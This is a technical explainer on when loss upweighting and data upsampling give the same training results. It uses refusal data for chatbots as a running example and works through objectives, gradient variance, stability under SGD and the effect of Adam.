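# Loss upweighting and data upsampling: when they match in training and when they do not

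## Two ways to make part of a training set count for more

Loss upweighting and data upsampling both make a machine-learning model learn more from some of its training data than from the rest. Upweighting multiplies the penalty for errors on the chosen examples, and upsampling shows the model those examples more often. Developers use them when a dataset holds too little of something that matters, such as text in a language with few speakers online, or refusal data, meaning examples in which a chatbot declines a harmful request. Because most requests to a chatbot are harmless, refusals make up a small part of a realistic training set unless the developer intervenes. The two techniques can produce different models in real training runs, although they are equivalent in theory and many papers swap one for the other without comment.

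### Losses, gradients and steps

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A training example pairs an input with the output the developer wants, such as a request and a good reply for a chatbot. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, the loss is small when the model gives the wanted reply a high probability. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so moving the parameters slightly against the gradient lowers the loss.

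Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every step would be slow. Training instead works through the data in batches, small random groups of examples, and takes a step after each one. A full pass through the training set is an epoch. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) the step is

θ ← θ − η·g

where g is the average gradient over the batch and η, the learning rate, sets how far to move.

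Developers of language models mostly use Adam or a close relative of it. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and dividing the first by the root of the second:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

θ ← θ − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m is the first moment and v is the second moment. Both start at zero, so they are too small early in training. The hats mark the corrected values, which at step t are m divided by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v divided by 1 − β₂ᵗ. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba's default settings were β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, so m averages over roughly the last ten batches and v over roughly the last thousand.

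### How developers apply the emphasis

Suppose a developer has a training set of 100,000 examples, of which 2,000 are refusals. The natural share of refusals, f, is 2%. The developer wants refusals to make up 10% of the training objective, so the target share, a, is 10%.

With loss upweighting, the developer samples the data as before and multiplies each example's loss by a factor before computing the gradient. Some training interfaces support this directly. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy*, the documentation of a fine-tuning service for language models, describes how the service multiplies the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) by that token's weight and adds up the results.

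Data upsampling leaves the loss function unchanged, and there are several ways to do it. The crudest is to add extra copies of the refusals to the training file. Instead of editing the file, a developer can use a weighted sampler, which draws each example with a probability that the developer sets. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, has one whose weights need not sum to one. If a shuffled file contains five copies of each refusal, the model sees each one exactly five times per epoch. A sampler that draws with replacement can match that only on average, so some refusals will come up twice and others nine times. A developer can also fix a quota, such as exactly five refusals in every batch of 50. Quotas have to be whole numbers, so a batch of eight cannot hold 10% refusals.

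The effect of a mixing ratio depends on the details of the data-loading software. Ray's *Weighted Dataset Mixing*, the documentation for a tool that streams several datasets into one, describes a default under which a dataset drops out of the mix once all its rows have been used. If the 2,000 refusals are mixed with the 98,000 other examples at 10 to 90, the refusals run out after 20,000 rows, and the remaining 80,000 contain none. Refusals still make up only 2% of the epoch, bunched at the start. To upsample them, the developer has to repeat the refusal dataset before mixing. The tool also draws each block of data from a single source by default, so with one worker and no gradient accumulation, a whole batch can come from one source unless the data is shuffled after mixing.

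### The matching rule

How large must the weights be to have the same effect as a given sampling share? Write L_R for the average loss over the refusals and L_O for the average loss over the other examples. The ordinary objective, the plain average over the training set, is

0.02·L_R + 0.98·L_O

and the developer wants

0.10·L_R + 0.90·L_O.

Upsampling gets there by drawing refusals 10% of the time. Upweighting starts from the first line and has to turn 0.02 into 0.10 and 0.98 into 0.90. The weight on refusals must be 0.10/0.02 = 5, and the weight on everything else 0.90/0.98 = 0.918. For any number of groups the rule is

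w = a/f

for each group, target share over natural share. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, use this notation and derive the same objective for both methods. The idea is much older than neural networks. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace it to importance sampling, a technique from statistics for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another: multiply each sample by the ratio of its probability under the distribution one cares about to its probability under the distribution one drew from. The a/f rule is that ratio for a dataset in which only the sizes of the groups need correcting.

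Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, state the result as a theorem about training on many languages at once. Their sampling scheme has a setting, the temperature, that raises the share of small languages. For any temperature, they prove, there is a set of loss weights that gives exactly the same loss over the full dataset, and each weight is the language's new sampling share divided by its natural one. A corollary extends this to gradients. Let G_R and G_O be the average gradients over the refusals and over the rest, at some fixed θ, and draw one example at random. Under upweighting its expected gradient is

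0.02 × 5·G_R + 0.98 × 0.918·G_O = 0.10·G_R + 0.90·G_O

and under upsampling it is 0.10·G_R + 0.90·G_O from the outset. Averaging over a batch of any size leaves the expectation where it was.

The target share is the coefficient on the refusals' average loss, not their share of the total loss. With a target share of 10%, if refusals have an average loss of 2 and other examples an average loss of 1, the matched objective is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 with either method, and refusals account for 18% of it.

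### Near misses

If a developer puts a weight of 5 on refusals and leaves everything else at 1, the coefficients are 0.10 and 0.98. These sum to 1.08, so refusals count for 0.10/1.08, or 9.3%, of the objective. The total loss is also slightly too large, at 1.18 instead of 1.1 with the average losses above. Under SGD, this is the same as training on the 9.3% objective with a learning rate 8% too high. Adam cancels most of this extra factor. Repeating each refusal five times in the file gives 10,000 refusals among 108,000 examples, which is also 9.3%. To keep the other examples at weight 1, the developer needs to give refusals the ratio of the two matched weights, 5/0.918, or about 5.44. The equivalent with copies is to include every refusal five times and 889 of them a sixth time.

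The gap grows as the weight increases. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) defines upweighting for two classes as giving the minority a weight equal to the majority-to-minority ratio and the majority a weight of 1. If refusals made up 2% of the training set, their weight would be 49. They would then carry half of the total weight, as intended, but the coefficients would sum to 1.96 instead of 1, nearly doubling the scale of the loss.

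Averaging within a batch can also make the a/f rule inaccurate. By default, PyTorch's standard loss for classifiers, *CrossEntropyLoss*, divides the sum of the weighted losses by the sum of the weights in the batch, while the a/f rule assumes division by the number of examples. Suppose a classifier has refusals as one of two classes and is trained with the matched weights on random batches of 50. In a batch with no refusals, the weight of 0.918 is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In a batch with two, the refusals get 18.5% of the weight instead of 20%. Averaged over all batches, their share is about 9.3%, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence, and it moves towards 10% as batches grow.

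In a language model, the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, so class weights can't upweight a particular kind of example, such as refusals. The developer instead has to get the individual losses, multiply them by the chosen weights, and decide what to divide their sum by.

### Sampling as a change of loss

The rule also applies beyond fixed groups. In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) studied a method from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program stores its past experiences and retrains on them, drawing most often those where its predictions were furthest off. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that non-uniform sampling under one loss has the same expected gradient as uniform sampling under another. This holds when, for every item, the gradient of the uniformly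 sampled loss equals the gradient of the other loss times the item's sampling priority, divided by the average priority. If refusals have a priority of 5 and other examples 0.918, the average priority is 1 and the condition gives the a/f weights.

Priorities may also depend on the current error. If a prediction is off by δ, the loss |δ| has a gradient of +1 or −1 with respect to the prediction, however large the error. Sampling items in proportion to |δ| makes the expected gradient proportional to δ, which is the gradient of the squared-error loss δ²/2 under uniform sampling. So a developer who samples hard examples more often has in effect switched to a loss that gives large errors more weight. In some environments, Fujimoto and colleagues replaced prioritised sampling with uniform sampling and the matching loss, and saw no change in performance.

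### Names that mislead

Because the objectives agree, researchers sometimes describe one method and run the other. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), "reweighting" means changing the probability of drawing each example, which is upsampling. *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (Choi, Xin and colleagues, 2023) defines "scalarization" as a weighted sum of losses but, following convention, implements it by sampling each task in proportion to its weight, because the expected loss is the same. Conversely, Li and colleagues point to work on data mixtures for language models that sets out to choose sampling probabilities but implements them as multipliers on the loss. LaBonte and colleagues note that the terms in their own field are inconsistent: what they call upsampling is "reweighting"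 in the paper by Idrissi and colleagues, and removing examples from the larger classes or groups is called "subsetting", "subsampling" or "downsampling", depending on the paper. A result about "reweighting" is therefore evidence about loss weights only if the methods section confirms that the experimenters multiplied losses.

*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training language models, has separate trainers for the two methods. One adjusts the proportions of data sources at intervals, and the other adjusts the weight of each example at every step.

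### What each method costs

Loss weights add almost no overhead to training. At a batch size of 50, the example dataset takes 2,000 steps per epoch with or without them, and every example appears once. *DomainPilot* (2026), a paper on data mixtures for fine-tuning, says the overhead is low because reweighting affects only the loss computation, so it causes virtually no extra data reading or coordination between machines.

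Adding copies of some examples either lengthens training or displaces other examples. If the developer keeps all 98,000 other examples and adds copies of the refusals until they make up 10% of the training set, the set grows to 108,889 examples and an epoch to 2,178 steps. That takes about 9% more compute if refusals are as long as the other examples. If the developer holds training at 2,000 steps, refusals take up 10,000 of the 100,000 places instead of 2,000, so 8,000 ordinary examples are left out. A sampler that draws with replacement would miss about 40% of the ordinary examples over those 2,000 steps, though uniform sampling with replacement would already miss 37%. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a paper on training incentives, cites both the skipped examples and the repeated ones as drawbacks of resampling.

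Subsampling instead balances a dataset by removing examples from the larger group. To bring refusals to 10%, the developer would keep 18,000 ordinary examples and throw out 80,000, and an epoch would shrink to 400 steps. Idrissi and colleagues report that an epoch took 39 minutes both with ordinary training and with sampling that balances the classes. It took 19 minutes when they cut every class down to the size of the smallest, and 5 minutes when they did the same for every group, where a group is a class combined with an attribute such as the background of a photograph.

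These differences make fair comparison difficult, because an experimenter can hold fixed either the number of steps or the number of passes over the ordinary data, but not both. They also mean that a sampling share controls two things at once. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these into exposure, the amount of data from a source that goes into training, and optimization scale, how strongly errors on that source drive the updates. Upsampling refusals raises both, while giving them a larger loss weight raises only optimization scale.

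### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Someone who calls upweighting and upsampling equivalent may be claiming any of the following:

1. The objective is the same: the average loss over the full training set is the same function of θ.
2. The expected gradient is the same: at any given θ, random batches average out to the same gradient.
3. The distribution of updates is the same: at any given θ, every possible step is as likely under one method as under the other.
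4. The final model is the same.

Matched settings, meaning loss weights of a/f or sampling shares of a, satisfy the first two by the algebra above, provided the software divides by the number of examples. They fail the third. Suppose we use SGD with one example per batch. With upweighting, 2% of steps use a refusal's gradient multiplied by 5, and the rest use an ordinary example's gradient multiplied by 0.918. With upsampling, 10% of steps use a refusal's gradient, and no gradient is rescaled. The average step is the same in both cases, but the individual steps differ, and An and colleagues measure this difference by the gradient variance. With Adam, even the average step can differ, because v depends on the squares of the gradients.

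The two methods produce the same final model in some special cases. If the developer computed the full gradient at every step, both methods would take identical steps from the same starting point, with either SGD or Adam, and reach the same model. With random batches, the final models still match if the loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, usually has such a loss, and *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) derives nearly the same fitted model from a weighted loss as from randomly duplicated examples. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers train on random batches and often stop while the loss is still falling, so sharing an objective does not guarantee the same final model.

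## Mathematical results for plain stochastic gradient descent

Under SGD, matched loss weights and sampling shares give the same average step but different individual steps. For simple models, researchers can work out the effects of this difference exactly, and most results favour sampling. Contrary to a well-known claim, weighting does not always give noisier gradients.

### One long step or several short ones

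*Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Karampatziakis and Langford, 2010) is based on the principle that an example with weight h should affect the model as h copies of it would. Multiplying the gradient by h breaks this principle because a gradient describes the slope of the loss only near the current parameters, and the slope changes as the parameters move. The multiplied step applies the first gradient h times. With h separate steps, each step reduces the error, so the next gradient is smaller.

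A linear model with squared loss shows how much this matters. The prediction is θ·x, where x is the list of numbers that describes the example. The target is y, the error is e = θ·x − y, and the loss is e²/2. The gradient is e·x, so every step on this example moves θ along x, and h steps in a row add up to a single move, θ ← θ − s(h)·x. Karampatziakis and Langford give the recurrence

s(h+1) = s(h) + η·(e − s(h)·x'x), with s(0) = 0

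where e is the error before the first step and x'x is the squared length of x. Its solution is

s(h) = (e / x'x)·(1 − (1 − η·x'x)^h)

which leaves an error of e·(1 − η·x'x)^h. One step with a multiplied gradient leaves e·(1 − h·η·x'x) instead. There is also a continuous version, in which the learner takes n times as many steps at a learning rate of η/n and n grows without limit. The remaining error is then e·exp(−h·η·x'x).

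With x'x = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the remaining errors are:

| Weight h | One multiplied step | h ordinary steps | Continuous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 25 | −1.50 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 49 | −3.90 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

At a weight of 5, the multiplied step goes only a little further than five ordinary steps. Above 10 it overshoots the target, and above 20 it leaves the error larger than before. Refusals would need a weight of 49 to make up half of the total weight if everything else stayed at 1. The learning rate matters as much as the weight because the formula depends only on the product h·η·x'x. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight of 25, multiplying the step leaves 0.75 of the original error, and repeating it leaves 0.78.

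The continuous version works for fractional weights such as 0.918, and it never changes the sign of the error. An update with weight 2 followed by one with weight 3 equals a single update with weight 5. Karampatziakis and Langford found formulas for it under several common losses, including the logistic loss of simple classifiers. The formulas require a linear model, in which all gradients for one example point the same way, and neural networks don't have that property.

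They tested the idea on four text-classification datasets. One test used active learning, in which the program picks the examples for a person to label and weights each by one over its chance of being picked, so some weights become very large. To match the accuracy of ordinary training, active learning with multiplied gradients needed more labels on two of the four datasets, while active learning with continuous updates needed fewer on all four. The continuous updates also made the learning rate easier to choose, even with every weight at 1. Under squared loss, 31% of the learning-rate schedules came within 0.001 of the best accuracy with continuous updates, compared with 3% with plain gradient steps. Under logistic loss, which is closer to what language models use, the figures were 11% and 5%. After a full search over schedules, the two methods' best accuracies were mostly very close.

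The early theory behind these updates was limited and concerned regret, which is the total loss a learner incurs while seeing examples one at a time, minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. Karampatziakis and Langford proved only that regret grows no faster than under ordinary gradient descent for squared loss with all weights equal to 1. Chen and Orabona (2023), in *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates*, proved that the continuous updates have a better upper bound on regret than plain gradient steps, including when weights are large. A better bound doesn't guarantee lower regret in every run, but in Chen and Orabona's experiments, too, the continuous updates tolerated a much wider range of learning rates.

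Chen and Orabona's proof has a gap, but their result still holds. The proof requires the first and third derivatives of the loss, with respect to the prediction, to have the same sign, and they list the logistic loss as one that qualifies. But its third derivative changes sign at the decision boundary, so the condition fails for examples that the model still misclassifies. A simpler argument proves the result for any convex loss, meaning one that never curves downward. The quantity that their bound depends on is convex and is smallest for an "implicit" step, which uses the gradient at the point where the step ends. The continuous step is at least as long as the implicit step and at most as long as the plain one, so it can't give a larger value than the plain step.

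For upsampling in practice, the table shows the correct direction of the difference but exaggerates its size for moderate weights. In a shuffled file with five copies of each refusal, the copies of any one refusal are roughly 400 batches apart, not back to back. The updates in between may undo part of the progress on that refusal, or they may complete it, since other refusals probably push the parameters in a similar direction. Averaging within the batch also reduces the effect, because in a batch of 50, a refusal with a weight of 5 supplies a tenth of an ordinary full-length step.

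### Is weighting always noisier?

Even when no single step overshoots, the steps of the two methods scatter differently around their average. Fix θ and draw one example at random. Let Q_R be the mean squared length of the gradients of refusals, and Q_O the same for the other examples. Under upweighting, 2% of draws are refusals, and their gradients are 5 times as long, so the squared lengths are 25 times as large. The mean squared length over all draws is

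0.02 × 25·Q_R + 0.98 × 0.843·Q_O = 0.5·Q_R + 0.827·Q_O.

Under upsampling it is

0.1·Q_R + 0.9·Q_O.

For any number of groups, with natural shares f_i and target shares a_i, the two formulas are

upweighting: Σ a_i²·Q_i / f_i

upsampling: Σ a_i·Q_i.

These are second moments, so subtracting the squared length of the average gradient gives the gradient variance. The average gradient is the same for both methods, so the method with the larger second moment also has the larger variance. With batches of B independent draws, both variances are B times smaller, so the same method still has the larger variance. An and colleagues derive the same formulas for groups whose members all share one gradient.

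If refusals and other examples have equally long gradients, the second moment under upweighting is 1.33 times that under upsampling. For any two groups with equally long gradients, the ratio is 1 + (a − f)²/(f·(1 − f)), where f is the upweighted group's share of the data and a is its target share. The ratio rises to 3.7 at a target share of 25% and 12.8 at 50%.

Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that loss weights give at least as much gradient variance as the matching sampling shares, with no condition on the gradients (Theorem 2). They also claim that the gap grows as the sampling temperature rises above 1 and small languages get more emphasis (Theorem 3). The proof of Theorem 2 takes the squared gradient outside the sum over languages. The remaining inequality, Σ a_i²/f_i ≥ 1, is true, but taking the squared gradient outside assumes that every language has the same mean squared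 gradient, which the theorem doesn't list as a condition. The proof of Theorem 3 builds on the same step.

Without the assumption, upsampling can have the larger second moment. In the running example, the second moment under upweighting minus that under upsampling is 0.4·Q_R − 0.073·Q_O, which is negative when Q_O exceeds 5.4 times Q_R. For two groups, this threshold is always the ratio of the two matched weights, here 5/0.918. Because Q measures squared lengths, the gradients of ordinary examples need to be only about 2.3 times as long as those of refusals for this to happen.

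That could easily happen once a model has learned to refuse. Under the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the score of the right answer is proportional to the probability that the model gives to wrong answers. If that probability is 2% on refusals and 10% on ordinary examples, and the examples are otherwise alike, the ordinary gradients are 5 times as long and Q_O is 25 times Q_R. Upsampling is then the noisier method. Early in training, or whenever the model is still bad at refusing, the assumption of equal gradients is either closer to the truth or wrong in the other direction, and upweighting is noisier. Li and colleagues measured noisier batches under weighting when they trained a translation model, so their conclusion can hold in practice even though the proof doesn't establish it in general.

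Schlegel, Chung and colleagues (2019) had already stated the conditions more carefully in a reinforcement learning paper, *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction*. They studied programs that learn to predict the results of one way of acting from data collected under another. Such a program can correct for the mismatch by weighting each stored experience or by resampling experiences in proportion to the same weights. Schlegel and colleagues prove that resampling has equal or lower variance than weighting if the size of an update is independent of its weight. They expect this independence early in learning, when the model is wrong almost everywhere, but consider it unlikely later, when the model is accurate in some situations and not in others.

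Another of their theorems replaces independence with a condition on the sizes of the updates. Resampling does better if, for some constant c, the squared update is larger than c divided by the weight for every experience with an above-average weight, and smaller than that for every experience with a below-average weight. If all gradients within a group have the same length, the running example meets this condition exactly when Q_O is less than 5.4 times Q_R.

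They also warn that large weights hurt resampling, because it draws the same few experiences repeatedly and may never draw some others. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 100,000 examples with weights of 5 and 0.918, it is about 75,000. At a target share of 50%, it would be about 7,800.

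### The sampling share with the least noise

A developer can also combine the two methods. Suppose we draw refusals with a share s_R and other examples with a share s_O, then correct each group with a loss weight of a_i/s_i, so that the objective stays the same. Pure upweighting is the case s = f, and pure upsampling is the case s = a. The second moment for any choice is

Σ a_i²·Q_i / s_i

and we want the shares, adding up to 1, that make it smallest. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one group to another must change nothing, so a_i²·Q_i/s_i² has to be the same for every group. That gives

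s_i proportional to a_i·√Q_i

and a second moment of (Σ a_i·√Q_i)². The best sampling share is thus the target share adjusted for the typical length of the group's gradients. Pure upsampling is optimal only if all groups have equally long gradients. Pure upweighting is optimal only if gradient lengths are inversely proportional to the weights, which in the running example means that ordinary gradients are 5.4 times as long as those of refusals.

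The table sets Q_O to 1 and varies the length of the refusals' gradients:

| Refusal gradients compared with others | Upweighting | Upsampling | Best sampling share | Second moment at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as long | 5.33 | 1.80 | 25% | 1.44 |
| Equally long | 1.33 | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Half as long | 0.95 | 0.93 | 5.3% | 0.90 |
| A quarter as long | 0.86 | 0.91 | 2.7% | 0.86 |

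The ratio of the second moment under upweighting to that under upsampling is always an average of the loss weights, so here it lies between 0.918 and 5. Compared with upsampling, upweighting can therefore reduce the second moment by at most about 8%, but can increase it up to fivefold. A developer who knows nothing about the gradients has good reason to prefer upsampling for keeping the second moment low, even though the general theorem is false.

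The rule for the best share is a version of a well-known result about single examples. *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2014) shows that the gradient estimate has the least variance when each example is sampled roughly in proportion to the length of its gradient. Fujimoto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for experience replay. They find that, among all combinations of a loss and a sampling scheme with the same expected gradient, the least noisy one pairs the absolute-error loss with sampling in proportion to the size of the original gradient. The size of an example's original gradient then affects how often it is sampled, but not the size of its step.

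Noise matters because it slows training. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), on importance sampling for neural networks, explains this by splitting the progress of a step into parts. If training should arrive at θ*, the expected squared distance to it after one step is

|θ − θ*|² − 2η·(θ − θ*)·ḡ + η²·M

where ḡ is the average gradient and M is the second moment. Upweighting and upsampling differ only in M. Since M comes with a factor of η², halving the learning rate halves the useful pull towards θ* but cuts the cost of noise to a quarter, so the choice between the methods matters less at low learning rates.

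*Safe Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2017) compares upper bounds on the error and finds that sampling by gradient length might converge up to n times faster than uniform sampling, where n is the number of examples. The n-fold speedup is the extreme case, in which nearly all of the gradient comes from one example. The usual obstacle is that finding the length of every example's gradient takes a lot of computation. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) tests approximations that take less computation on a polynomial regression and on handwritten digits. In these tests, a rule based on the gradient of the loss consistently gave lower variance than sampling in proportion to the loss. Balancing only refusals against everything else is easier, because it requires just the average gradient length for each of the two groups, which can be estimated from a small sample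 of each.

### Stability near a good minimum

Noise can also drive training away from a solution it has already reached. An and colleagues show this with a one-parameter model and two groups of data. The first group's loss is (θ + 1)²/2 − 1/2 when θ is zero or less, and zero otherwise. The second group's loss is (θ − 1)²/2 − 1/2 when θ is positive, and zero otherwise. The target shares are 0.4 and 0.6, so the objective has one minimum at −1, with value −0.2, and a better one at +1, with value −0.3. The natural shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the group whose loss produces the better minimum is scarce in the data, and the matched weights are 0.44 and 6.

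An and colleagues call a minimum stable if the expected squared distance from it never grows beyond its starting value. At the better minimum, with one example per step, the conditions are

upsampling (their Lemma 1): (1 − η·a₂)² + η²·a₁·a₂ ≤ 1

upweighting (their Lemma 2): (1 − η·a₂)² + η²·f₁·f₂·(a₂/f₂)² ≤ 1.

In each line, the first term is the squared effect of the average step and the second is the contribution of the noise. The conditions simplify to η ≤ 2 for upsampling and η ≤ 2·f₂/a₂ for upweighting. With the numbers above, the highest stable learning rate is 2 with upsampling and 1/3 with upweighting. Upweighting lowers the limit by a factor of 6, which equals the loss weight. At the worse minimum, where the weight is below 1, upweighting is stable up to a learning rate of 4.5. So with upweighting, only the worse minimum is stable at learning rates between 1/3 and 4.5.

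In one simulation, the learning rate is 0.5 and upweighted training starts at 1.1, close to the better minimum at 1. Each draw from the scarce group multiplies the distance to that minimum by 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, so the parameter goes from 1.1 to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, on the other side of zero. Draws from the common group have no effect until then, but now they pull the parameter towards −1, and the scarce group no longer has a gradient to bring it back. With upsampling at the same learning rate, each draw from the scarce group halves the distance to the better minimum, and training settles there.

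Larger batches shrink this gap. Take a direction in which only one group's loss curves, with curvature k, and average over B independent draws. The same calculation gives a highest stable learning rate of

2 / (k·(a + (w − a)/B))

where w is the loss weight, or 1 for upsampling. For refusals with a = 0.1 and k = 1, the limits with one example per batch are 0.4 for upweighting and 2 for upsampling. With batches of 50 they are 10.1 and 16.9, and with batches of 1,000 they are 19.1 and 19.8. A loss weight of 5 is thus a serious handicap with tiny batches and almost none with very large ones.

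Stability is the part of the theory that extends most easily to many parameters. An and Ying (2021), in *Combining resampling and reweighting for faithful stochastic optimization*, analyse a model with squared loss near a solution that fits every example perfectly. For ordinary SGD, the solution is stable if no eigenvalue of the matrix

(I − η·H)² + η²·(average of H_i² − H²)

exceeds 1, up to small terms. Here H_i is the curvature that example i contributes and H is the average curvature. If we put loss weights into this condition, the average of H_i² becomes a sum in which each group counts by its target share times its weight. Under upsampling it counts by its target share alone. Refusals with a weight of 5 then add five times as much to the noise term as they would under upsampling, just as in the one-parameter case.

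### What happens at small learning rates

At learning rates well below these limits, both minima are stable, but a run of unlucky draws can still carry the parameter from one to the other. To study this, An and colleagues switch to V-shaped losses, with one V centred on −1 and the other on +1, plus a very slight slope that lets training move between them. They approximate SGD by a continuous process that slides downhill while random noise shakes it. In a region where the gradient variance is a constant σ², the long-run probability of finding the parameter at θ is proportional to

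exp(−2·V(θ) / (η·σ²))

where V is the objective. Low points are more likely than high ones, and the preference is sharper where there is less noise.

With upsampling, σ² is a₁·a₂ = 0.24 around both minima. Lemma 3 then gives the probability at the better minimum, relative to the worse one, as

exp(2·(V(−1) − V(1)) / (a₁·a₂·η)).

With target shares of 0.4 and 0.6 this is exp(1.7/η), so upsampling always favours the better minimum. With upweighting, the noise is uneven. It is a₁²·f₂/f₁ = 0.018 around the worse minimum and a₂²·f₁/f₂ = 3.24 around the better one. Lemma 4 gives the relative probability as

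(w₁/w₂)²·exp(−2·f₂·V(1)/(f₁·a₂²·η) + 2·f₁·V(−1)/(f₂·a₁²·η))

where w₁ and w₂ are the matched weights. In the example this is about 0.005·exp(−45/η), which is practically zero. Upweighted training spends nearly all its time at the worse minimum, because there is too little noise there to get it out again. In a simulation at a learning rate of 0.12, the upweighted run started close to the better minimum and soon left it, while the upsampled run stayed.

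A mild imbalance can produce this result. In the example, the depth of each minimum equals the group's target share, so the condition in Lemma 4 reduces to f₂/f₁ ≤ √(a₂/a₁). With target shares of 0.4 and 0.6, upweighting favors the wrong minimum when the second group makes up less than about 55% of the data. At that threshold, the group's loss weight is 1.09.

But these results describe the very long run. The typical time that upweighted training needs to escape the better minimum grows roughly like exp(0.37/η), which is about 22 at a learning rate of 0.12 and about 10¹⁶ at 0.01. In a real training run with a small learning rate, the parameter would stay wherever it first settled, and the long-run probabilities would not predict the outcome.

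The example also fits refusal data imperfectly. Upweighting can choose the wrong minimum only if the emphasised group's minimum is the better one, which in this model requires a target share above half. With refusals at 10%, the ordinary data's minimum is better, and both methods favour it in the long run. Upweighting favours it far more strongly because its extra noise is at the refusals' minimum, which puts the group the developer wanted to emphasise at a disadvantage. A language model can also learn both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones, and near a solution that does both, the stability conditions are a better guide than a model with two competing minima.

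An and colleagues extend the small-learning-rate result to any finite number of minima in one dimension, if the minima have similar shapes. In several dimensions, they prove it only for losses made of separate regions, each with constant noise. They describe the general case, in which the noise varies from point to point, as an open problem.

Upsampling can fail in the same way when the groups' gradients differ in size. In an example by An and Ying, the target shares are again 0.4 and 0.6, but the second group's loss is five times as steep, so its minimum is better and much sharper. Ordinary SGD, with examples drawn at their target shares, left the better minimum after several steps at a learning rate of 0.04. An and Ying balance the noise at the two minima by drawing each group in proportion to its target share times its slope, then correcting with loss weights. The same rule gives the least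 noise. In this example, the second group is drawn 88% of the time with a weight of 0.68, and the first group 12% of the time with a weight of 3.4. Training then stayed at the better minimum.

Whether leaving a sharp minimum is a failure depends on the goal. An and Ying want the lowest point of the objective, as a chemist does when looking for a molecule's most stable shape. They note that SGD's drift towards flat minima is often welcome in deep learning, because models at flat minima tend to do better on new data. The extra noise from loss weights could in principle help for the same reason, but none of these theorems covers performance on new data.

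An and colleagues also ran a simulation without competing minima. A program learns the long-term values of 32 positions on a ring, where each move is one step left or right. The values are for a player who moves either way with equal probability, but the program learns them from the moves of a player who favours one direction. If that player went one way 90% of the time, the loss weights would be 0.56 for moves in that direction and 5 for moves in the other. With plain updates at a learning rate of 0.1, the weighted estimates got worse as the player favoured one direction more strongly, while the resampled ones stayed close to the true values. For their neural network tests, they switched to Adam, which rescales every step, so the limits on the learning rate derived here don't apply to those tests.

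## How Adam and gradient clipping treat loss weights

Under SGD, a loss weight of 5 makes a refusal example's gradient five times as long, and the step grows with it. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by that gradient's usual size, which removes some of the weight's effect, and gradient clipping can remove more. How much of the effect remains under Adam depends on which examples affect the parameter and how many of them share a batch.

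### A factor on the whole loss

Suppose a developer multiplies every loss by the same number c. All gradients grow by c, so m grows by c and v by c². The ratio in Adam's step becomes

c·m̂ / (c·√v̂ + ε) = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε/c)

which is the original ratio with a different ε. An SGD step would be c times as long. *CreditFilter* (2026), a paper on token weights for training language models by reinforcement learning, states this as a lemma. The lemma requires that the factor applies from the first step and that no clipping takes place.

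Adam's ε is usually too small to matter. But at the default ε of 10⁻⁸, a parameter whose gradient stays at 10⁻⁸ moves at half the full rate, and multiplying the loss by 5 raises that to 83% of the full rate.

A factor that changes partway through training doesn't cancel at once, because m adjusts within tens of batches and v takes about a thousand. Raising the overall scale of the loss mid-run therefore makes Adam's steps temporarily longer. *CreditFilter* calculates the effect for a steady gradient and a loss that quadruples after 100 steps. Adam's steps peak at 1.93 times their normal length about 15 steps after the change, and they are still 12% longer than normal 300 steps after it. If both averages have settled before the change, the peak is 3.23 times the normal length.

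Under Adam, multiplying the loss by a factor that stays constant throughout training is almost harmless, so weights of 49 and 1 work nearly as well as the matched weights for the same target share, even though they almost double the scale of the loss.

### A weight on part of the data

Loss weights can still affect training under Adam. A weight cancels only if it is the same for every gradient. A weight on one group changes how much that group contributes to the batch gradient, and Adam rescales this combined gradient without separating it by group.

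Take a parameter for which the refusals' average gradient is −6 and the other examples' average gradient is 0.5. Without weights, the expected gradient is

0.02 × (−6) + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.37

so training lowers the parameter. With the matched weights it is

0.10 × (−6) + 0.90 × 0.5 = −0.15

so training raises it. Adam divides both numbers by something positive, which can't reverse the direction.

Li, Dong and Airoldi (2026), in *Soft-Min-SNR as a Smoothed KL*, make the same distinction for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These models are trained on many noise levels, and each level often has its own loss weight. Multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect under SGD as changing the learning rate. Under Adam, the constant cancels except for its effect through ε and the clipping limit. Weights that differ between noise levels change both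 of Adam's averages.

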